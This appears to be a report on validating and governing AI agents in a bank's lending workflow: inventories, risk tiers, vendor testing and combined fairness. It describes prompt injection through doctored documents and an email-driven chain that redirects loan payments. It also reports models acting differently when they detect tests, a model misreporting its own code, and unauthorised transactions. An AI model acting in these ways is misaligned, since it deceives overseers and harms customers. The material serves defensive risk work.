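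A list of suppliers would not reveal how much the agents share. Of the ten possible pairs among the five agents, only one shares a supplier, but six share a foundation model. A purchasing department that checked for excessive reliance on one vendor would probably find no problem. The bank can find the common dependence on X only if each vendor discloses which foundation model it uses, so the contract should require vendors to disclose this and to report any switch to another model.

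Nagaraj and Lee recommend listing foundation models, instruction templates, tool definitions and the document collections that agents search as separate inventory items, with version control and independent review. The inventory is there so that someone knows to calculate how much risk a shared model adds, which is a separate step.

Some shared components also act as delayed handovers between agents. When the offer agent changes an account number in the customer database, the payment agent may read the new number a week later. Neither agent called the other, so a graph drawn only from direct messages would omit the link.

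### An inventory that can stop agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj take the idea further with a design they call "Inventory-as-Code", which connects the inventory to the software that runs the agents. An agent without the status "validated" in the inventory cannot run, even if engineers have installed it.

Listing the agents begins with a program that finds them automatically by scanning the files in which engineers configure them. It runs on a schedule and whenever somebody changes a file. From each file it records the foundation model and version, the tools, a fingerprint of the instructions, and the other systems the agent declares it depends on.

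At registration, the agent receives an identifier and a risk tier, and the software adds it to the graph with arrows from the systems it depends on. If any of those systems is missing from the inventory, a person must review the case before the agent can be marked as validated.

The agent must then pass validation before it leaves the development environment. For agents in the highest tier, this includes trying to hijack them with hidden instructions, testing extreme values in every tool call, and collecting at least 500 samples of their reasoning as a baseline for later monitoring. Agents in the lowest tier need only a check on the distribution of their outputs.

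Under the blocking rule, the software stops any agent that fails its tests and every agent downstream of it, however many links away. This includes downstream agents that passed their own tests. In the lending example, if the credit agent failed, the software would also stop the offer and payment agents. The document and fraud agents would continue.

Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that the stopped agents are exactly the failed agent's descendants in the graph. They start from any agent that the rule has stopped, trace back to the stopped or failed agent that caused it to stop, and repeat. If the graph has no loops and a finite number of agents, the trace must end, and it can end only at an agent that failed its own test.

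The paper then simulated an inventory of 17 agents with 15 links. It forced a trade execution agent to fail and let every other agent pass. The rule stopped six more agents, and the remaining ten kept running, including three others in the highest tier. One of the six, a report formatter, was three links away from the failure. The paper's explanation of that case includes a link missing from its table of dependencies, which is a small reason to let software trace the routes.

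The simulation confirms that the program follows the rule. This result was almost guaranteed, because the rule defines the affected agents as those downstream and the program then counts them. No language model ran, and the failure was an instruction in the code. The simulation did not test whether errors in a real bank travel only along the declared links. Containment is still useful because agents that the software has stopped can do no further damage, but a failure can also reach agents that the graph does not place downstream.

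Narayanan and Nagaraj draw an arrow when one agent uses another's output or calls it as a tool, so their graph shows handovers but not shared components such as foundation model X. They deal with a new version from the provider separately, by suspending the agents it affects. A bank could add X to the graph as a separate node, with arrows to the four agents that run on it. The graph would then show that a failure of X would stop all five agents, including the fraud agent, which runs on Y but reads the document agent's output.

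### Where the blocking rule is weak

This system would not catch the "revenue" error, because the rule applies only after an agent fails its own tests. Every agent in the graph could be marked "validated" while the workflow makes bad loans every day. Only testing the agents together could produce the failure that triggers the rule.

A more technical difficulty is that the proof requires a graph without loops, while agents often send work back for correction or negotiate over several rounds. Even an ordinary delegated task is a loop if the definition is read strictly, because the helper uses the request and the requester uses the answer. Narayanan and Nagaraj "unroll" a loop by making a separate copy of each agent for every round, up to a fixed limit, so five agents with a limit of ten rounds become 50 points in the graph.

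Unrolling the loop makes the mathematics work again, but all ten copies of the offer agent are the same software, so any fault validators find in it applies to every round. For deciding what to stop, it is simpler to treat all the agents in a loop as one unit. Software that applied the rule directly to a loop could also lock it permanently. If two agents exchange drafts and both depend on a third that fails, the rule stops both. After engineers repair the third agent, neither of the two restarts, because each is still downstream of the other, which is stopped. Checking only for failed agents, and ignoring stopped ones, avoids the problem.

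Agents also form links at run time. The graph contains the dependencies that engineers declared, but an agent with access to a directory of other agents can choose a new helper in the middle of a task. Logs can reveal such links afterwards, so a bank should regularly compare the logs with the declared graph. Rare links can take a long time to appear. If the credit agent handles 1,000 applications a day and consults an undeclared agent in one out of 5,000, there is a 37% chance (0.9998^5000) that the logs from a five-day week contain no example. Adding every possible link to the graph would not solve the problem, because in a well-connected bank almost everything would then be downstream of everything else, and a single failure would stop the whole system.

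Agents that leave no configuration file are harder to find, because discovery works by reading those files in the places where the bank's engineers keep them. An employee can build such an agent inside an office program, or a supplier can add one to software that the bank already uses. OSFI expects institutions to survey their staff periodically for unlisted models, but a survey finds only those that employees realise they are running. It is harder for an agent to stay out of login and billing records, because nearly every agent needs a login and somebody has to pay for its use of a foundation model. The bank can compare these records with the inventory and follow up on any login that matches no entry, especially one that is active overnight.

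The last weakness is the cost of stopping a business line. All the other agents in the lending example are upstream of the payment agent, so if any of the five fails, no loans go out. Suppose the bank tests each agent daily, and a test wrongly fails a sound agent 1% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm each day is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, which means about 12 working days a year without payments. A lending manager facing this will press for easier tests, much as JPMorgan's investment office pressed its model validators.

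A bank can reduce the harm from a failure by planning a substitute for each link. If the document agent fails, employees could read the bank statements. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 applications a day would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour days. The bank may decide to process only the urgent ones, a choice it is better to make before a failure.

Substitutes matter most when the stopped agents are controls. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, the failure of the trade execution agent also stopped the agents that monitor position limits, calculate exposure to trading partners and raise alerts when the bank breaches a limit. Stopping them makes sense, since their data might be wrong. But the bank would still hold its existing positions, and it would be unable to monitor them just after its trading agent had malfunctioned.

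### Ranking agents

SR 26-2 bases a model's materiality on its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects, and on its purpose. Neither factor directly measures whether a system can act without anyone's approval. OSFI's rating factors do include the level of autonomy. Nagaraj and Lee propose ranking agents by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius.

An agent's autonomy is measured by the number of steps it takes between human checkpoints. Reversibility is the bank's chance of noticing a harmful action in time and undoing it. Blast radius is everything a failure can reach, such as accounts, records, money and other agents.

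Hsu and colleagues offer a finer reversibility scale with twelve classes of action. Reading records is at the bottom, and drafts and recommendations are only slightly higher because a person can discard them. Moving money is close to the top. Changing access rights and creating new agents, which can expand what the system can do next, rank above it.

Narayanan and Nagaraj combine similar ingredients into one number:

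risk score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score adds 0.5 for each tool that only reads internal data, 1 for each that reads external data, 2.5 for each that can make a reversible change, and 5 for each that can make an irreversible one, up to a total of 20. The highest possible result is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

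One agent in the simulation searches company documents with 60 read-only tools. Adding up its tools without a limit would rank it close to the most dangerous agents. The formula caps the tool score at 20, which gives the agent an overall score of 9.2 and puts it in Tier 3. But the cap also hides important differences, because four irreversible tools, such as four ways of sending money, get the same tool score of 20 as the 60 harmless ones.

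If the payment agent has those four tools, an impact of 9, and a clerk who approves each payment, its autonomy is 1 and its score is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 20, or 13.4. That puts it in Tier 3, where the validation gate checks only the distribution of its outputs. The document agent, with an impact of 5, no individual review and two modest tools, scores 16.2 and is in Tier 2. If the clerk's approval is ineffective, the payment agent's autonomy is really 5 and its score is 35, near the top of the scale.

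A bank could therefore move its most dangerous agent from the highest tier to the lowest by adding an approval button. Hsu and colleagues offer a good solution, which is to classify autonomy by what reviewers do. Their evidence includes how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Testers can also insert plausible but wrong proposals to see how many the reviewers catch, and intercept the rest before they do harm. If the clerk approves everything within seconds, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier regardless of how engineers configured it.

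### Expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee also adapt the formula for expected credit loss:

expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

If an agent has the same small chance *h* of a harmful action at every step, and the steps are independent, it gets through *T* steps safely with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The probability of at least one harmful action is therefore

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

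With *h* = 0.001, that comes to about 1% for 10 steps, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The risk rises almost in proportion to the number of steps at first and then flattens, reaching only 86% at 2,000 steps. Nagaraj and Lee describe the increase as "super-linear" when *h* is small, which would mean that doubling the steps more than doubles the risk, but this doesn't follow from their formula. In practice, the risk could rise more steeply if early mistakes make later ones more likely, but then *h* is not constant and the formula doesn't apply.

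Severity depends on how much of the damage the bank can undo. If staff notice 80% of wrong payments in time and recover half of those, they recover 40% overall, and severity is 0.6 of the amount. For an agent that takes 10 steps to pay out a $100,000 loan, the expected harm is about 0.01 × 0.6 × $100,000, or $600. The calculation is useful mainly for comparing safeguards. Halving the steps between checkpoints reduces the figure by nearly half, and so does halving the largest payment the agent can make.

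Multiplying three averages also assumes that the factors vary independently. Nagaraj and Lee warn that an attack raises all three at once, because the attacker induces harmful actions, hides them from the staff who might reverse them, and uses permissions the agent doesn't normally use.

| | Normal session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harmful action | 1% | 50% |
| Share of the money lost | 60% | 90% |
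| Money within reach | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Averaging each row and multiplying the averages gives an expected harm of about $1,700 per session. Calculating the harm for each kind of session before averaging gives $7,300, more than four times as much, with over nine-tenths of it coming from attacks. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the correct figure was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of the simulated episodes but produced 98% of the worst 1%. The simulation's parameters, like the table's, are invented. The inventory should therefore record every permission an agent holds, including those it has never used.

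### Ranking paths

Even a correct rank for an agent can be a poor guide to the risk of the route it belongs to. If each of the five lending agents takes 20 steps, each agent has a 2% chance of a harmful action at *h* = 0.001. An application that passes through all five without a human checkpoint goes through 100 steps, which raises the chance to 9.5%. OSFI tells institutions to rate models from outside suppliers "on a standalone basis". Taken literally, this would mean rating Vendor A's document agent without considering its place in the workflow.

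Permissions also combine along a path. Banks have long relied on separation of duties, the rule that no one person may perform both halves of a risky task. For example, an employee who can change the account a payment goes to should not also be able to release the payment. In the lending example, the offer agent may update an applicant's bank details, because businesses sometimes change banks, and the payment agent may pay approved loans into the account on file. Each permission is reasonable, and the two belong to different agents.

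A fraudster who has taken over an applicant's email could write to the offer agent after approval and ask it to change the payment account. The offer agent would update the database, and the payment agent would send the money to the new account. Separating these duties between two clerks works because the second might ask why the account changed that morning. The payment agent's instructions don't tell it to check this, so one deceptive message is enough to get the account changed and the money sent, even though the duties are formally separate.

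*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* describes a type of governance failure in which permissions that are each valid on their own combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised. It proposes registers of what each agent can do and maps of how agents depend on one another, but its simulations concern lending decisions and drift, so they do not test this proposal. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar chain in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. They would record the combined action in the entry for the whole system, along with the points at which a control could interrupt it. Both arguments are based on how the systems are designed, and neither source reports how often such chains occur in banks.

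Banks can adapt a check they already use on employees' access rights. Staff list the pairs of permissions that should never be combined, such as changing payment details and releasing payments. Software starts from every point where an outsider can supply text, follows the links through the graph, and records the permissions of each agent it reaches. If these include a forbidden pair, the bank ranks the path as high risk, whatever the ranks of its individual agents. The search has to include shared components, because the payment route above runs through the customer database.

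This check produces many false alarms when agents share many resources. Four of the five lending agents use the same case file, so the software would flag an applicant's text as able to influence all four. Reviewers can narrow the results by checking what each link can carry. Free text can contain a misleading instruction, but a field that accepts only a dollar amount can contain little more than a wrong amount.

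Once the bank has found a dangerous path, it can often break it with a small change. It could let the offer agent request a change of account but not make one, and have an employee confirm the change by calling a number already on file. Nagaraj and Lee similarly recommend routing irreversible actions in general through a separate process that involves no agent and has its own authorisation. This would limit the offer agent's work very little, since few applicants change banks between approval and payment.

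## Validating one agent bought from a vendor

Somebody has to test the credit agent before the bank can mark it as validated in its inventory. Vendor B built the agent on foundation model X, which another company runs. The bank's validators can read the instructions the bank wrote and record every tool call. They cannot see X's training data or its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. They often cannot see its reasoning either, because the provider hides it or supplies only a summary. Vendor B may know little more about X than the bank does.

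### Conceptual soundness

Validators can go through a scorecard's variables and ask, for example, why a late payment takes a certain number of points off a firm's score. X has no comparable list of variables. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC accept that for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. The guidance excludes agents, but a bank can borrow the idea and compare the credit agent's recommendations with those of experienced underwriters.

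Validators can also examine the design around X. Interpreting an unusual set of accounts may require a language model, but ordinary software can and should divide debt by revenue. Validators can use their usual methods to check every step that engineers move into fixed code. They should also ask whether the agent receives the information it needs, such as the dates a revenue figure covers.

An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of soundness, even when the provider reveals it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on tests and safeguards for a model released in September, describes a substantial drop in how often the model's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour. Astra can also control the content of its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent's plausible explanation for declining a loan may therefore omit what led to the recommendation.

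### Design, data and vendor disclosure

Validators of a scorecard ask for the loan data used to develop it. OpenAI discloses little about Astra's training data beyond saying that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them. A bank cannot tell from this whether the data included biased lending decisions or the cases it plans to use as a test. Its data review has to focus on what it can inspect, such as the lending policy the agent retrieves, the examples in the agent's instructions and the credit-bureau reports. The bank should test the agent on unpublished applications.

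The design review also has to establish which foundation model is answering. When Anthropic's apps flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, they had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Through the API, a flagged prompt got a refusal unless the tester had enabled a fallback. Validators who scored only the answers could have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. The bank therefore needs a log of which model handled each request, which Vendor B may not provide by default.

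SR 26-2 treats validation of vendor products as an important part of model risk management, whether the bank's own staff or outsiders do it. The Federal Reserve and OCC want banks to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to document and evaluate any changes made to suit the bank. They acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. The rules on suppliers apply to agents more directly than SR 26-2 does.

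In 2023 the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC issued joint guidance on third-party relationships, covering planning, due diligence, contracts, monitoring and termination. A bank stays responsible for any activity it hires a supplier to perform. The guidance suggests contract terms on audits, performance reports, incident notices and subcontractors. If a supplier will not provide information, the bank should document the gap, look for other evidence or controls, and decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. The guidance strengthens the bank's negotiating position but does not oblige Vendor B to disclose anything.

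The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks since January 2025 and prescribes some of the contract. Every contract for technology services must cover matters such as where the supplier processes data, the level of service, help during incidents and the right to terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank must also obtain rights of access, inspection and audit, and have a plan for leaving the supplier. These rights mainly concern resilience and security. An auditor could inspect Vendor B thoroughly without learning how often the credit agent misreads a set of accounts. Vendor B also cannot grant access to X that it does not have itself.

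A bank should therefore write its testing needs into the contract before it signs. For the credit agent, it could ask for:

- the exact version of X, with notice before it changes
- any instructions that Vendor B adds and the bank cannot see
- test results for the complete agent, including the number of trials and every failure
- full logs of tool calls
- a test environment that matches the live one, with permission to attack the agent in it

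Few developers publish safety test results for their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card. Business products were the worst documented, with no public information in 66% of the index's safety fields. Their vendors tended to offer security certificates instead. HubSpot, for example, reported that its agents had undergone penetration testing but did not publish the method or results.

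The index measures what developers publish, and they may run tests that they don't publish. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. A bank that signs a confidentiality agreement may get more information. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, so a product sold only for lending would not appear.

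Vendors may offer the foundation model's system card in place of results for the agent, but the Astra card contains evidence against accepting that. OpenAI placed several models in workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, conditions meant to provoke mistakes. Without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 38.0% rate of unauthorised transactions. Adding the policy to its instructions cut the rate to 7.4%, with no change to the foundation model. Hsu and colleagues accept vendor results as one input to a bank's assessment, but still require testing of the agent as the bank has set it up.

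### Outcomes analysis with repeated trials

Validators can do much of the outcomes analysis for the credit agent without waiting for borrowers to default, by running it on past applications for which underwriters have agreed on the correct handling. Because the agent's behaviour varies between runs, they should give it each application several times.

Suppose the agent handles an application correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over *k* attempts:

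probability that every attempt succeeds = *p*^*k*

probability that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the chance that all five attempts succeed is 59%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.999%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. The second is informative when there is a way to pick out the successful attempt, as when a programmer keeps whichever version of a program passes its tests. A loan applicant gets one decision, and the bank has no such test, so it should ask for the first figure.

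Repetition also distinguishes two kinds of failure that can produce the same average. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every application, while another might always succeed on 90 applications out of 100 and always fail on the other ten. Over five attempts, the first handles 59% of applications correctly every time and the second handles 90%. The second agent's failures are easier to deal with because validators can find out what the ten applications have in common and send similar ones to a person, whereas the first agent's failures have no such pattern.

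Attackers can also try more than once. In its tests of multi-turn attacks, OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n* attempts. The security firm Gray Swan tested Astra against instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as web pages or documents. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, which used different attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. At that rate, if attempts were independent, a fraudster who tried 15 doctored bank statements would have a 3.1% chance of getting at least one through.

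Validators need to score an agent's actions as well as its answers. The credit agent might recommend the right decision after opening another customer's file, and the payment agent might report one payment after making two. In a good test, software compares the log of tool calls and the final state of the test database with what should have happened. OpenAI likewise scores the safety of the actions taken as well as the final response in its tests of agents.

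A person who reads only the agent's report can be misled. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes checking runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that grading software had marked as cheating. The model's account was so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from those in its account by enough to change what the solution did.

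The bank needs a separate count of the actions that its controls block. If the credit agent tries to edit a customer record and the database refuses, no harm results, but the bank has learned that its safety depends on the database's permissions. Hsu and colleagues recommend recording attempted and blocked actions, consistency across equivalent inputs, and recovery from errors, among other measures. They keep the measures separate because a composite score could hide one forbidden payment behind good average performance. They also want banks to set the pass marks before testing begins.

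### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose validators run *n* independent trials that are representative of live applications and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%. At 1,000 applications a day, the agent could still mishandle one a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to establish that. The validators need about 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.01%, or one mishandled application every ten days.

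An agent is likely to pass such a test only if it is much better than the bound. One that fails once in 100,000 applications has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. With one failure, the validators would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same bound. Once engineers fix the fault, the repaired agent needs new test cases, because rerunning the original ones mostly shows that the fix works on those cases.

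Somebody also has to judge the results. At 15 minutes each, 30,000 trials would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of one person's work. Grading software is faster but misses some failures. If it misses one failure in five at random and detects none in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

The formula fails more seriously when the trials are not representative. Suppose 2% of applicants, or 20 a day, upload statements covering more than a year, and the test set contains none of them. The agent could pass 3,000 trials without a failure and still mishandle all 20 of these applications each day, plus about one of the others, so the bound for the whole workflow is 21 a day.

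Repeated trials can also make a sample look larger than it is. Validators might reach 3,000 trials by running 300 applications ten times each. If the agent either always fails or never fails on a given application, the nine extra runs add no information about other applications. The bound is then 3/300, or 1%, which allows up to ten failures a day. Repeated runs measure how much results vary on the same application, but validators need more applications to find rare kinds.

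Fraudsters choose their inputs, so a random sample of applications won't represent what they submit. If ordinary applicants trigger a weakness once in 100,000 applications, a fraudster who discovers it may be able to exploit it every time. The bank therefore can't conclude from a low failure rate that the agent has no such weaknesses, and has to look for them by attacking the agent.

### Sensitivity tests and evaluation awareness

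Validators test a scorecard by making small changes to its inputs. With an agent, they can also check whether the results change when they vary things that should make no difference, such as the order of the documents, the format of a date or the wording of the summary. Random variation makes these results harder to interpret. If the agent handles 90 of 100 runs correctly with one wording and 85 of 100 with another, chance could easily explain the gap. Validators would need almost 700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

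The most troublesome input to vary is any sign that the agent is being tested. A made-up company name or a customer account with no history could reveal the test. A model's detection that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it undermines the test if the model then behaves differently. A model may follow rules more carefully in a test or, as OpenAI points out, act carelessly because it has mistaken a real setting for a toy one.

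Laboratories have reported more of this in 2026. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. At the second-highest effort setting, it found explicit signs of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo had three days for its tests. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

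More realistic tests reduce evaluation awareness. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra complete the last part of each with simulated tools. Signs of awareness appeared in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either Astra's or GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Evaluation awareness therefore probably does not explain the whole improvement, although this method detects only awareness that appears in the written reasoning.

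Developers can look further because they can examine a model's internal workings. In its June system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that tests and real use appeared largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations, but that the effect on behaviour had so far been modest. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a finding from the company's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice that Mythos made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audit's scenarios are not a sample of ordinary office work, and as cheema complains, the card gives little estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

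A small outside experiment gives some idea of how large this effect could be. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. Adding a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only cut the rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

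If an agent behaves better when it recognizes a test, pre-approval testing will understate its failure rate, however many trials the validators run. Suppose the credit agent recognizes half of the trials as tests and never fails in those. If the validators run 3,000 trials without a failure, only 1,500 are evidence about live use, and the upper bound doubles to two failures a day. If the agent recognizes every trial, the test sets no upper bound. The bank cannot tell how many trials the agent recognized, because it usually cannot see the agent's reasoning and never has measurements of the model's internals.

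Validators can make it harder for the agent to detect that it is being tested. They can use real past applications, including the messy records, in a copy of the live systems. They can also run the agent in shadow mode, in which it receives the day's real applications while software intercepts its actions and employees make the decisions. An easy additional check is to repeat some trials with an added line telling the agent that it is being tested. If its behaviour changes, the bank knows that its results depend on whether the agent detects a test. If nothing changes, the agent may be consistent, or it may have detected the test both times.

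### Limits of use and Agent Reliability Profiles

Validation of a scorecard ends with limits on its use, such as a ban on scoring start-ups. An agent also needs limits on its actions, and the bank needs a way to check whether they hold. Hsu and colleagues propose a record called an Agent Reliability Profile, which includes a statement for this purpose. The statement asserts that an agent works reliably at a given level of autonomy, in a given setting, for given kinds of action and under given controls. Each part implies a test that the agent or the bank could fail. For the credit agent, the statement might look like this.

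| Part | Limit for the credit agent | Finding that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Works alone, but refers uncertain cases to an underwriter | It makes a recommendation on an uncertain case without referring it |
| Setting | Loans of up to $250,000 to established firms | It processes a start-up's application |
| Actions | May read, analyse and recommend; may not change customer details | Its login allows it to edit a customer record |
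| Controls | Full log of tool calls; limit on steps per case | The limit appears in the policy but not in the running software |

The Profile also contains "floors", which are conditions the agent must meet regardless of its other results. In one of the proposal's examples, an agent that drafts reports on suspicious transactions fails if it invents a single fact. The Profile expires after a set period (one month in that example) or as soon as a listed change occurs, such as a new kind of action or the removal of a critical control.

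Three levels of assurance indicate how strong the evidence in the Profile is. At the first, the bank compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At the second, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the third, a qualified outsider runs the same tests. The overall level is the lowest among the four parts, so it stays at the first if a claim about human review is untested, even when an outsider has tested the agent's permissions. Hsu and colleagues would report results from a shared benchmark separately. A benchmark with hidden, changing scenarios allows comparisons between banks, but it may differ from the systems in which any one bank uses the agent.

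No bank has yet shown that Profiles work. The proposal is based partly on established ideas, including operating limits from automated driving and graded assurance from computer security, but it contains no pilot results. The first planned trial would check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. Hsu and colleagues leave open how many times to repeat a test, how to keep benchmarks trustworthy when agents recognise them, and which measures predict real incidents. A bank that fills in every field of a Profile will still have to choose its own number of trials and deal with agents that recognise when they are being tested.

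The Profile also excludes fairness, explainability, data governance, consumer compliance and the adequacy of cybersecurity, leaving them to other frameworks. This is a large omission for a lending agent, because the credit agent could stay within every limit in the table and still recommend rejecting applicants from one group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another.

A bank can set its limits to match the evidence it has. If 3,000 clean trials leave an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of mishandled applications and the agent handles 1,000 applications a day, a loan limit of $250,000 means that up to $250,000 a day could depend on a mishandled application. Lowering the limit to $50,000 cuts that figure to $50,000 without another trial. SR 26-2 describes a similar arrangement, with restricted use or closer monitoring, for a model that a bank needs before validation is finished.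 The bank could start the credit agent on 100 randomly chosen applications a day and have an underwriter check each one before the offer goes out. In 30 working days it would have 3,000 more trials from its own applicants.

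## Testing the agents together

Suppose all five lending agents have passed validation, and each handles 99% of applications correctly. If an application comes out right only when every agent gets it right, and the agents' errors are independent, the chance of a correct result is

0.99^5 = 95.1%

At 1,000 applications a day, about 49 would contain an error, although each agent makes only about ten.

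Whether the agents' errors are independent has a limited effect on the total. The number of flawed applications would range from ten a day, if all five agents always failed on the same ones, to 50, if no two ever did. The upper limit is the sum of the agents' separate error rates, and it holds as long as those rates hold in live use and an application goes wrong only when an agent does. If a bank finds 80 flawed applications a day, at least one of those conditions has failed. An agent may make more mistakes with the other agents' output than with its test cases, or applications may go wrong while every agent meets its specification, as with the "revenue" figure.

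Later agents can repair earlier errors. If the five agents work in sequence and each corrects half of the errors that reach it, an error by the document agent, which comes first, has four chances of repair, while an error by the payment agent, which comes last, has none. The share of flawed applications then falls to about 1% × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = 1.9%, or 19 a day. But an earlier agent can also make a later one less accurate. If validators tested the credit agent on tidy summaries written by employees, its error rate might rise from 1% to 5% on the summaries that the document agent writes. Without repairs, the workflow would then produce 87 flawed applications a day. The five validation reports would be the same in each case, so the bank cannot tell from them whether to expect 19, 49 or 87 flawed applications a day.

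### Fair decisions that combine unfairly

The theory is older than today's agents. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied classifiers, which are programs that sort people into outcomes such as "approve" and "reject". They mainly used a standard called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purposes of a task must have similar chances. If *p*(u) and *p*(v) are the chances of a good outcome for two people, and *D*(u, v) measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the task, then

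|*p*(u) − *p*(v)| ≤ *D*(u, v)

Two equally qualified people must therefore have equal chances. Dwork and Ilvento proved that classifiers for two different tasks can each meet this standard alone but violate it when they compete for the same person. Their example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose a recruiter bids half the time for each of two equally qualified people. A seller of household goods outbids the recruiter whenever it bids, which is 80% of the time for the first person and 20% for the second, because the first is more likely to buy. The first person then sees the job advertisement 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5), and the second sees it 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), although each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task. The fraud agent in the lending example has a similar priority, since it can hold a loan that the credit agent recommended.

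A validator who compares groups' approval rates at each agent separately can also miss differences in the final outcome. Dwork and Ilvento describe two groups that each have a 75% approval rate. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance, while half of group A are certain of approval and the other half have a 50% chance. If people can try twice and need only one approval, 93.75% of group B succeed but only 87.5% of group A. In the lending workflow, an applicant needs approval from both the credit agent and the fraud agent, which reverses the result. If both agents gave applicants these same chances and decided independently, 56.25% of group B would get through (0.75²), compared with 62.5% of group A.

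Dwork and Ilvento also showed that unfair components can form a fair system, so a failed component test does not prove that the workflow is unfair. They point out that order matters when places are limited. If the bank had a daily lending budget and took applications as they arrived, a firm that applied in the afternoon could lose out to a weaker one that applied in the morning. When all the applicants are known in advance, one remedy is to shuffle the list before applying a fair classifier.

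*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a comparable proof about safety. It defines a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a dangerous set. The proof uses two families of numbered agents, each safe on every input when run alone. A pair with one agent from each family is unsafe exactly when their numbers match. With 100 agents in each family, 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs would be unsafe, and a validator who tried 50 pairs at random would have about a 61% chance of finding no unsafe pair.

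The same paper treats a group of agents as a single larger agent. Validators can therefore, in principle, test a workflow with the methods they use on one agent. These proofs show that safe or fair components can form an unsafe or unfair system, but not how often this happens in a bank.

### The Santander argument

Three researchers at the Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group, make the fullest version of this argument for banks in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They distinguish six ways that controls on single agents can fail to control the group. This report adds the lending examples and tests below.

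| Type of failure | How it could happen in the lending example | Test of the whole workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Each agent passes its own fairness check, but one group receives fewer loans | Compare completed loans by group |
| Interaction | The offer agent splits large loans in two because the fraud agent clears small ones faster | Compare offers with the fraud agent switched on and off |
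| Shared environment | Several agents react to the same bad default figures, and one industry gets no loans | Replay a bad month and count approvals by industry |
| Information passed between agents | A fraud suspicion in the case file lowers the credit agent's recommendation after staff have dismissed it | Run the application with and without the note |
| Permissions | The offer agent changes an account number and the payment agent pays into it | Attempt the whole chain from an applicant's email |
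| Accountability | Nobody is responsible for the loan that resulted from the "revenue" error | Pick flawed loans and ask staff to name the owner |

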